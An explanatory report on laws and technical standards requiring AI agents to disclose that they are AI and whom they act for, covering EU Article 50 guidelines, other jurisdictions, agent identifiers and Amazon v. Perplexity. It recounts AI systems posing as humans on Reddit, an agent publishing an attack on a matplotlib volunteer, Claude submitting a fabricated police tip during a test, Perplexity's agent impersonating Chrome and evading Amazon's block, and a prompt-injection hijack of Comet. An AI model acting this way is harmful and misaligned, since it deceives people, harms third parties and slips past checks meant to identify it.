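The best-known case of concealment was an experiment by University of Zurich researchers, who ran AI accounts from late 2024 until early 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and in some of them the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second AI model had guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

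The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nothing showed members that they were reading any. They found out in April 2025, when the moderators made the experiment public. Many were angry that they had confided in or argued with people who did not exist. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

This is the only well-known incident in which the effect on people was measured. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. That is evidence of influence, but a reader persuaded by a good argument isn't necessarily worse off. The researchers had no AI accounts that disclosed that they were AI, so the result also can't show what the concealment contributed. California's law would probably not have applied, since the accounts were not selling anything or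 trying to sway an election.

In February 2026 an agent caused trouble even though it was known to be an AI. It had submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program maintained by volunteers. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, saw from the agent's website that it was an AI and rejected the change because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of prejudice.

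Shambaugh knew he was dealing with a machine, so a rule requiring only that agents say they are AI would not have helped him. He did not know whose machine it was, so he had nobody to complain to. An anonymous person later claimed to have set up the agent but denied telling it to write the post. The post attacked a volunteer's reputation and took up his time, and nobody has put a figure on either harm.

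The third case occurred on 18 July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and submitted it, and the tip reached a police force.

The message began "I may have information regarding this case", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It then described a sighting of someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

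A reader could not have known from those words that a machine had written them. If the police had followed up on the tip, they could have wasted time, raised a family's hopes or questioned an innocent person. But Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the submission was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the effects of this and similar cases, some of them also on government websites, as minimal. The company was judging its own conduct, but nothing the police said contradicts that assessment.

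A label saying that a machine had sent the tip would have made it easier to discard, but the tip would still have been false. California's law would not have required a label, because nobody at Anthropic intended to mislead the police or sell them anything. The police objected to both the tip and the delay. They learned that a machine had sent it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later.

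## 2024 to 2026: the law begins to require agents to identify themselves

Fifteen days after Claude submitted the false tip in Philadelphia, the European Union began requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI. The rule is Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to inform those people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

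Article 50(1) binds only the provider, meaning the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It doesn't bind the deployer, who uses a system under their own authority for purposes that aren't purely personal. The car rules similarly bind the manufacturer and not the driver. Article 50(1) also applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive, unlike California's 2018 law, which was narrow because it required that intent.

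The AI rule is stricter in one respect than the rules for cars, which don't require older vehicles to add a sound. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to every system within its scope, including those already on the market. This is reasonable because providers can usually add a disclosure with a software update rather than a recall.

The article does not mention agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how the article applies to them in guidelines published on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duty began. The full text is annexed to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

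### The four conditions

The Commission divides the article's opening words into four conditions that must all hold: the system must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the interaction must be with natural persons.

The first condition excludes traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. A rule-based chatbot such as ELIZA might therefore not have to identify itself, although some judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment took it for a person.

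Interaction means a two-way exchange in which people can give the system input and it can respond, by text, voice or physical action. One question and one answer are enough. A gate that recognises faces does not qualify, because it only collects data. The person doesn't have to start the exchange, which matters for agents because they often make the first contact. The Commission also counts AI content or actions that elicit a human response.

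An interaction is not direct if the AI's output reaches people through someone else. When a customer-service worker uses AI to help draft a reply and then sends it, the customer is dealing with the worker. But the duty still applies if an employee merely could step in. A service that mixes AI and human replies must identify the AI ones, unless a person acting as the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. It is unclear whether this exception would cover an employee who approves hundreds of AI drafts an hour.

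Natural persons include professionals and employees as well as consumers. The condition excludes exchanges between computer systems whose output is not meant to reach a person.

None of the four conditions requires the person to be a user or customer of the AI system. A receptionist who answers an agent's call has the same right to be told they are talking to an AI as the patient who sent the agent. Article 50(1) therefore covers affected third parties as well as users, but only those with whom the system interacts.

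### Two facts an agent must disclose

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers agents that can deal with people while making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. The European Commission expects these agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. It wants the principal disclosed so that people know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

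Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet once customers start using it. They must then build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. *Show your work* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the requirement more broadly, as covering every situation where such interaction is possible. The difference would matter for an agent that visits hundreds of websites in an hour, because a person could be reading at the other end of any of them, though usually nobody is.

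The fallback rule requires the agent to disclose itself "as such", meaning as an AI agent, but does not repeat the requirement to name the principal. The Commission probably intended to require both, since the earlier sentence about the principal has no such limit, but a provider could argue otherwise.

Agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorising or reporting on a task. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, summarises this as a duty to repeat on whose behalf the agent is acting. But this part of the paragraph concerns what the people instructing the agent are told, and they already know it is acting for them. The more useful reminder for them is that the agent may be relying on another AI system's output instead of a person's answer.

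### What counts as telling someone

Providers may choose how to inform people. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that introduces itself as AI, an email with an AI label at the top, and a voice system that identifies itself at the start of a call. Several other methods fail if a provider uses nothing else:

- a notice in the terms and conditions, the documentation or a web address;
- metadata or a watermark that people can't perceive during the interaction;
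- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a purely technical description, such as a statement that the system uses LLMs (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots);
- a distinctive tone.

The word "assistant" is particularly unhelpful when an agent acts for someone else. An agent that says "I'm Ms Costa's assistant" on a call tells the listener whom it represents, but it sounds like a human secretary and so conceals that it is a machine.

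Carmakers can rely on a sound because most pedestrians know roughly what a vehicle sounds like, but no established sound means "this is an AI". The Commission accepts that tones may help people with impaired vision recognise an AI system, but only if they are used alongside words.

One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, complaints handling, and companion chatbots that people may become attached to. They warn against labelling too often, because people stop noticing labels they see all the time.

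Providers must also ensure that a system discloses that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. This could require substantial changes to existing products. Gausen and colleagues found that models told to deny being AI usually do so, so a provider that lets its customers write such instructions will need to prevent those instructions from overriding the disclosure.

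These rules have no technical standard comparable to the decibel tables in the car rules. The EU has a voluntary code of practice from June 2026, but it covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. For Article 50(1), the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves providers to work out adequate measures, taking the guidelines into account. An authority can check whether an agent's first sentence contains a disclosure, but it has no agreed test of whether listeners notice and understand it.

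### When nobody has to be told

A provider need not disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". To use this exception, the provider has to identify the people likely to encounter the system, including those it was not built for, and consider what an average member of that group would realise. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. It points out that people who know chatbots and agents exist can still fail to recognise one, as the experiments on written conversation found.

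Systems that qualify include coding assistants for professional developers, tools that only trained health workers use, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify, because customers may think a person is replying. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify either.

If the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume a lower level of knowledge and attention. Under the guidelines, the provider of a system open to the general public cannot rely on the exception at all if that public includes vulnerable people to whom it would be less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. An agent that telephones strangers will hardly ever qualify for the exception, because its provider cannot choose who answers.

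The other exception in the article covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's example is an AI undercover agent. The authorising law must protect third parties' rights and set out when such systems may be used, but it doesn't have to name a particular AI system. The exception does not cover systems that let the public report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes a witness's statement must identify itself.

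The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. According to the guidelines, researchers testing whether people can tell a voice system from a person would not have to tell participants which one they are hearing. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit might have been exempt from Article 50(1) for the same reason, although its use of commercially available models would weaken that argument. The exclusion does not override research ethics or data protection law.

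### Booking a table three ways

Suppose Ms Costa, a private individual in Lisbon, asks an AI agent to book a table for four at eight o'clock.

All four conditions are met when a waiter answers the agent's phone call. The waiter is still a natural person while working for a business. The rule applies even though the request is genuine and Ms Costa doesn't want to deceive anyone. The agent could comply by opening with "I'm an AI system calling on behalf of Ms Costa". Google's original Duplex calls would have broken this rule.

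Other duties may also apply to the call. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and Article 50(4) requires professional deployers to disclose deepfakes, which can include a realistic synthetic voice. Reed Smith, an international law firm, criticises the guidelines for not fully explaining whether one announcement can satisfy both Article 50(1) and Article 50(4). Ms Costa has no duty under Article 50(4) because she is using the agent for a personal purpose, but a company using one to book a client dinner might have that duty.

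**By email.** The agent writes to the restaurant and can answer any reply, so this is also an interaction. An AI label at the top of the message, together with Ms Costa's name, would meet the guidelines, but a hidden tag in the email's metadata would not. If the agent only drafts the message and Ms Costa checks it and sends it herself, the restaurant is dealing with her and needs no notice.

The restaurant may also have an AI agent reading its inbox. An exchange between the two agents falls outside Article 50(1) if no person is meant to see the output. But the guidelines also cover an agent that deals with people through other agents. If the restaurant's agent asks the manager whether the kitchen can cater for a nut allergy, Ms Costa's agent may still have to disclose that it is an AI, though the manager would learn this only if the restaurant's agent passed it on.

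When the agent books through a web form, it types a name, a time and a party size into the restaurant's booking page. Software checks for a free table and confirms the booking. The waiter later sees "Costa, 4, 20:00" on a screen, as if Costa had filled in the form herself. The waiter has not interacted with the agent, so Article 50(1) probably does not apply.

Article 50(2) is unlikely to help people recognise an agent that fills in a booking form. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 do not count web requests and browser actions as AI-generated content if people are not meant to perceive them directly. Actions that people can perceive as text do need a mark, and these could include a note in the form's comments box. But the mark only has to be machine-readable, and the form may well strip it out.

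At this point the law no longer covers the waiter, though the agent can still affect them. Suppose the agent reserves tables at four restaurants so that Ms Costa can choose later, and cancels three of them at seven o'clock. Three restaurants are left with empty tables, and none can tell that a machine made the bookings. If the agent gave her real name, they know more about who is responsible than about what made the bookings. An agent that booked by telephone without disclosing that it was a machine could leave them in the same position.

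A form that a person reads is harder to classify, and the guidelines don't settle whether submitting one is an interaction. The tip in Philadelphia arrived through such a form. A lawyer could argue that sending a tip is an action eliciting a human response, and therefore an interaction, because its purpose is to get someone to act on it. Another could reply that a form with no way to answer the sender does not allow a two-way exchange.

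### When a business builds on another firm's system

EU law makes it harder for developers of enterprise platforms to leave disclosure to their customers. A company that offers an agent under its own name is the provider, and must ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI, whoever deploys the agent. If a restaurant chain buys such an agent and uses it unchanged, the duty stays with the seller.

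A buyer that alters the product, however, can become a provider itself. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies an existing system, perhaps with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the new system, while the original provider remains responsible for the original one. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether even rebranding another firm's system could make them its provider.

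Many agents are built on a general-purpose model from another company, such as Claude or GPT. Article 50 applies to systems and not explicitly to models. A booking company that builds its agent on someone else's model has to make the agent identify itself. The Commission only encourages the model's developer to help, for example by training the model to identify itself. DLA Piper concludes that a business can't get rid of the obligation by outsourcing the technology.

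These rules identify a responsible party in simple cases, but responsibility is harder to assign on the enterprise platforms. A business that writes an agent's instructions, connects it to the company's email and gives it a name, without retraining the model, could be a deployer of the platform's agent or the developer of its own system. If it is only a deployer, Article 50(1) imposes no duty on it, even if it told the agent to pose as a person. The platform would then be responsible for an instruction it didn't write, unless it had prevented customers from giving such instructions.

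### Does the law require agents to name their principal?

The article requires that people be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". This wording supports a duty to disclose that an agent is AI, but its support for naming the principal is much weaker because it contains nothing about whose system it is or for whom it acts.

The Commission's best argument is based on the rule's purpose. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, describes the aim as helping people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they are told. A waiter deciding whether to hold a table for an AI caller needs to know whom it is calling for. However, a court can use a rule's purpose to choose between possible meanings of its text, and this text is hard to read as imposing a duty to name the principal.

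The law's history also counts against the Commission. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that the word "agent" never appears in the Act, and that the Commission considered but decided against adding provisions on agents through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The duty to name the principal was also missing from the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published for consultation on 8 May, and first appeared in the final version.

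A second extension has attracted less attention. Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas paragraph 31 covers agents "capable" of doing so. A browsing agent with access to its user's email can write to strangers, even if its provider sells it as a research tool. Conventus Law thought the draft had already expanded the duty from cases where interaction was certain to cases where it was plausible.

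*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, calls the result a "decisively agentic reading" of the article. Reed Smith observes that the extent of these expectations isn't obvious from the article, and that businesses will have to meet them without irritating customers through repetition.

An authority would have a strong legal case for fining a provider whose agent concealed that it was AI. It would have a good chance of losing in court if the agent disclosed that it was AI but did not name its principal. Until a court decides, cautious providers will probably follow the guidelines, since adding a name to an opening sentence is easy.

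Identifying the principal may reduce their privacy, though. People can ring a shop to ask a price, or a clinic to ask whether it offers a certain treatment, without giving their names. Paragraph 31 includes no exception for such enquiries, so someone who sends an agent to make one would have to be identified. A rule that applied only when the agent made a commitment, such as a booking or a purchase, would protect the restaurant without identifying people who are only asking.

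Most of the other changes between May and July also favoured the person on the receiving end.

| | Draft, May 2026 | Final version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the principal | Not required | Required |
| Agents covered | Those designed to interact with people | Those capable of interacting with people |
| If the provider can't predict contact with people | Instruct the agent to disclose itself | Build disclosure into the architecture as well |
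| If someone asks whether it is AI | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required |
| Obvious cases | Several factors to weigh | The same factors, but almost no doubt may remain |
| Who can use the crime exception | Public authorities and private firms such as banks | Public authorities |
| Law authorising the crime exception | Must specify the AI system | Need not name a particular system |

The last change went the other way, and gives investigators more freedom to adopt new AI tools without new legislation.

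### Penalties, and who enforces the rule

A provider that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined no more than €60,000. When setting the fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

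National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. Ireland has divided the work among its industry regulators. The law also covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable.

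Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, whether or not they are a customer. The waiter in Lisbon could complain without having to prove any loss. But people who never realise they spoke to a machine will not complain, so authorities will have to find those cases themselves, perhaps by testing agents as they test other products.

There is little evidence of enforcement so far. Reed Smith, writing after the duty took effect, reported that mainly consumer and data protection authorities were scrutinizing synthetic content, and that market surveillance authorities had yet to begin enforcing Article 50. Some regulators have started by explaining the rule. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has published advice for providers that explains the four conditions and then discusses agents. Penalties on this scale may influence large companies before anyone imposes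 one, but there is no evidence yet of how many agents comply.

### Disclosure laws outside the EU

Most other disclosure laws protect people who use an AI service or buy something through one. The table shows whether each law would require an agent booking for Ms Costa to tell the restaurant's staff that it was AI.

| Law | In force since | Who must be told | Restaurant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, consumer transactions | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | Consumers who clearly ask a business | Not covered |
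| Maine, consumer transactions | September 2025 | Consumers who might otherwise be misled | Not covered |
| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Users | Not covered |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Users who might be misled, and users known to be children | Not covered |
| China, labelling rules | September 2025 | Users, and people who come across the content | Possibly covered by phone |
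| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Users | Probably not covered |

Utah's law originally took a similar approach to consumer transactions but required more of licensed professionals, who had to disclose generative AI whenever clients interacted with it. Since 2025, they have had to disclose it without being asked only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive data and personal advice on health, money or law. The state also protects a business from penalties for failing to disclose if its system identifies itself at the start of an interaction and throughout, which gives businesses a reason to do more than the minimum.

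In Maine, businesses must give clear notice, whether or not the consumer asks, if they use a chatbot or similar technology in trade in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. The law applies even if the consumer didn't choose to use the chatbot, so it also protects someone who gets an unsolicited call or message from a company's AI sales agent. It therefore covers some affected third parties, but only when the machine is acting for the seller, so it doesn't protect a business that receives a call from a consumer's agent.

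The New York and California companion laws cover people who form relationships with chatbots. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, and California requires one every three hours for children. Neither law has much to do with agents that contact strangers. Another New York law, in force since June 2026, protects people who never chose to use an AI system by requiring advertisers to disclose when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer.

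Federal law comes closest to covering the phone call. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers generally need prior consent to use such a voice when calling mobile phones. FCC rules also require artificial-voice messages to begin by identifying the person or business responsible for the call. An American restaurant might therefore be entitled to know whom the agent was calling for, but not that it was an agent. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices too, but it had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

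The FCC's interpretation also became easier to challenge in June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled that federal trial courts do not have to accept the agency's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore decide that a conversational agent is not an artificial voice as Congress meant the term.

The federal government could override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because that requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. AI companies argue for a single national rule for much the same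 reason as carmakers once did. But the states had no such requirement for cars before the federal rule, whereas a federal AI standard could leave people with less protection than some states already give them.

China's rules focus on content. Providers must attach labels that people can see or hear to several kinds of AI output, including simulated conversation and synthetic speech, and must add hidden labels to the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers when they find one, which also protects people who never used the AI system. Users can ask the provider for an unlabelled copy, but must then label it themselves. For audio, China's technical standard accepts either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long sounds that spells "AI" in Morse code. Listeners who don't know Morse code wouldn't understand the rhythm, and the European Commission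 considers that kind of signal insufficient by itself.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to notify users in advance that a product or service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and to label the output of generative systems. The Act separately defines "affected persons" as people whose lives, safety or basic rights an AI system significantly affects, and gives them a qualified right to an explanation, but not to advance notice. Companies that fail to notify users face fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), although the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

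## 2024 to 2026: identification that only other software can read

When Ms Costa's agent books a table through a web form, a web server receives the request and no person sees it arrive. Because a server can read signals that people never see, researchers and engineers have proposed agent identifiers. These are pieces of information in an agent's messages or web requests that show an agent is involved, and possibly which one.

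*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described how identifiers for agents could work. An identifier would cover images and recordings, which can be watermarked, as well as actions that can't, such as buying a plane ticket. In a web request, the identifier could be an extra line in the header, where browsers and servers exchange technical details.

An agent might identify itself in everything it sends, or only in important actions such as purchases. When it makes a payment, the bank, the seller, or both might see the identifier. The identifier could show only that an agent was involved, or identify the particular agent, which would help anyone investigating an incident.

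It could also lead to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, a record that might give safety-test results for the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, the goal its user set, and the names of its developer, operator and user. If people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the card to find the company operating it and ask that company to shut it down.

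The company that runs an agent as a service is in the best position to add the identifier, because everything the agent sends passes through the company's systems. But people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the identifier out. Chan and colleagues suggested that websites could discourage this by turning away agents without one. A bank, for example, might accept only agents from operators it trusts.

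They also warned that if useful websites admitted only approved agents, people might have to use one of a few large companies, however it treated their data. A free certification service could reduce this risk, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt has done for websites by giving any site a free security certificate. Privacy is harder to protect, because a detailed record of what an agent does is largely a record of what its user does.

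Companies have so far built more modest systems. Websites have three main ways to recognise an agent, and all of them identify a product or company rather than the user or the user's goal.

### How a website recognises an agent

The simplest method is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or bot sends with each page request to identify itself. The sender can write anything there, so the string doesn't prove who sent it. In Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Eric Rescorla, who used to work at the browser maker Mozilla, points out that Chrome's own string also mentions Mozilla and Safari. Some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi, a browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's string.

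An accurate string may not be enough either. If a person and an agent share a browser, a string that names the browser doesn't show which of them clicked "buy".

Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that all bots, or particular named bots, should stay away from. This works only with bots that give their real name and comply voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues found that agents carrying out a user's task often ignore the file. The AI company Perplexity defends this by comparing its assistant to a human assistant, who wouldn't need to check robots.txt before reading a page.

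Network addresses are harder to fake. A company can publish the addresses its agents connect from, and a website can check whether a request came from one of them. A match shows that the request came through that company's network, but not which of its products or customers sent it. The company has to keep the list up to date, and the list doesn't cover agents that run on a user's own computer and connect from home. Operators that want to hide can also use residential proxies, which make their traffic appear to come from ordinary household connections.

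A signed request offers stronger proof. The operator creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other under its web domain. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature using the published key. If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.

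But anyone can register a domain and start signing. A valid signature from an unknown company shows only that the company sent the request, so the website still has to decide whether to trust the company. A thief who obtains a company's secret key can sign as that company until it replaces the key. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a website can't use a missing signature to distinguish an agent from a browser.

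Signing is also easier for some agents than for others. ChatGPT Agent runs in a browser on a computer OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI can keep the key to itself. An agent in a browser on the user's laptop would need either to keep a key on the laptop, where the user or an intruder might copy it, or to have the company's servers sign each request.

At the end of 2025, only 7 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined published both stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Of the 30, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

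The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to make signing common. It set up a working group called Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was supposed to submit specifications for signing, and a way for bots to supply more information about themselves, by April 2026. That information might eventually include some of what Chan and colleagues wanted on an agent card.

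Progress has been slower than that. The group's remit covers agents that act for users, search engines, and crawlers that collect training data. But according to the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* slides, the group's first meeting revealed no clear view of the scope. In April 2026, when the specifications were due, Nottingham's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) still listed possible uses to help the group decide. The signing protocol was still a draft in July.

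Some engineers worry that signing reveals too much. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, proposed a system that would let a website separate wanted bots from unwanted ones and limit how many requests bots make, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit website operators who only want to control traffic, but it would be less useful to a restaurant owner who wants to know who made four bookings for the same evening.

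### Showing whom an agent acts for

If OpenAI signs a request, the restaurant can tell that the agent is OpenAI's, but not that it is acting for Ms Costa. To show that it is acting for her, she needs to delegate authority to it in a form that software can check.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that engineers could do this by extending existing standards. One is OAuth 2.0, which people already use to let one app read their calendar in another. Suppose Ms Costa has an account with a restaurant-booking service. Her agent sends her to the service's login page, where she allows the agent to make bookings but not to change her payment card. The service then issues the agent a token, a code that it presents with each request. The agent never needs her password, the service can record the agent's actions separately from hers,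 and she can cancel the token at any time.

A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds a signed statement of who logged in. Both work best when the website supports them and already knows the user. A restaurant that has never dealt with Ms Costa would need something like a verifiable credential, a statement signed by an organisation the restaurant trusts.

The EU wallets mentioned in the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 could help provide one. EU law requires member states to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official proof of who they are, by the end of 2026. But proof of Ms Costa's identity doesn't show that a particular agent may act for her. She would also have to sign a statement specifying the agent, what it could do and for how long.

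To protect users' privacy, Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a user could browse anonymously, the agent should by default show only that somebody has authorised it.

Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else, is easier with some of these methods than others. Anyone can copy a user-agent string or type Ms Costa's name into a form. Nobody can forge a properly signed credential without the key, so an impostor would have to steal the key or a token. The impostor could then act as her until she or the issuer cancelled the stolen key or token. An agent could also avoid the system by posing as a person. Chan and colleagues warned that if websites responded by demanding proof of identity, agents might supply fake or stolen documents.

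Instead of stealing credentials, an attacker may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it follows them as if they came from its user. Rescorla describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet, Perplexity's browser, to summarise a Reddit page containing such instructions. The attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from the user's Gmail. A website would have received valid credentials throughout. Credentials can show that Ms Costa authorised her agent, but not that she wants what it is doing now.

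### Amazon and Perplexity

Comet was also the subject of the first major lawsuit about an agent that did not identify itself. Its assistant can search for products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's version of events. Amazon noticed the assistant in August 2025, although Comet presented itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, as its conditions of use required, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

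Amazon argued in the letter that it couldn't protect customers from a hijacked agent if it couldn't tell which visitors were agents. It also complained that Comet might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add items to a delivery already on its way. Amazon said publicly that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and accept a shop's decision not to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants.

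Perplexity called the letter bullying, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. The company argued that its assistant worked for the user, and that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that interfered with its advertising. The assistant can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to place at the top of search results.

Rescorla largely sided with Perplexity, arguing that people install Comet because they prefer it to Amazon's own pages, and that if a shop can insist on identifying and excluding an agent, it could do the same to a browser that blocks advertisements. That answers the complaint about the shopping experience well. The habit of copying Chrome's user-agent string explains why Comet might have done so at first, but not why Perplexity would release a new version designed to get past a block, if Amazon's account is accurate.

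Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on an earlier case, in which a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

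On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as where to click but never connect to Amazon's servers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person", and worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who used agents.

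Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit went back to the lower court.

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents or ruling out other kinds of claim. Rijo's summary, that retailers now face agents "no statute lets them bar", goes further than that. The judges' reasoning also depends on how Comet works. ChatGPT Agent browses from OpenAI's computers, so a court might decide that OpenAI does access the websites the agent visits. ChatGPT Agent, the one agent that signed its requests, would then have less protection under this ruling than an agent that passed itself off as Chrome.

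The court did not decide whether agents have to identify themselves. Amazon can still require it in its terms of service, but those terms bind its customers, whom it may not want to sue. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, saw problems whether or not such terms are enforceable. If they are, people could get into legal trouble for using an ordinary tool on a site whose terms they never read, and if they aren't, a website that has clearly refused agents has no legal support.

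### What happens to agents that identify themselves

Amazon blocked Comet after recognising it. Because sites can easily turn away an agent that identifies itself, a developer might prefer to make its agent look like Chrome so that sites let it in. A rule that requires only agents to be open puts those that comply at a disadvantage.

Pattison and colleagues are more concerned about websites that secretly hinder agents. A site could slow an agent down, hide some results from it or return an error, and the user would probably blame the agent. A company that offers its own shopping assistant would have a motive to do this to competitors' agents. Nobody can easily tell how common this is, because a slow page or a missing result may have an innocent cause.

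Their proposal would require agents to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them. In return, platforms would have to disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why. Users could then switch to another agent or shop. A platform can tell an agent that it has been refused, and on what grounds, without revealing how it detected the agent, which answers the possible objection that disclosure would help attackers.

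Openness alone would not stop a dominant shop from announcing that it blocks every agent except its own. Pattison and colleagues therefore add that restrictions should address a concrete risk and go no further than necessary. Preventing fraud or server overload would be an acceptable reason. Platforms told them that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A support group could also have a good reason to keep its forum for humans. Protecting a company from competition would not be an acceptable reason, and protecting its advertising revenue might not be either.

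Amazon would dispute the last point, though many smaller websites that depend on advertising would have a stronger case. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may already use ad blockers, and that websites could charge agents small fees instead. No one knows whether those fees would replace the lost income.

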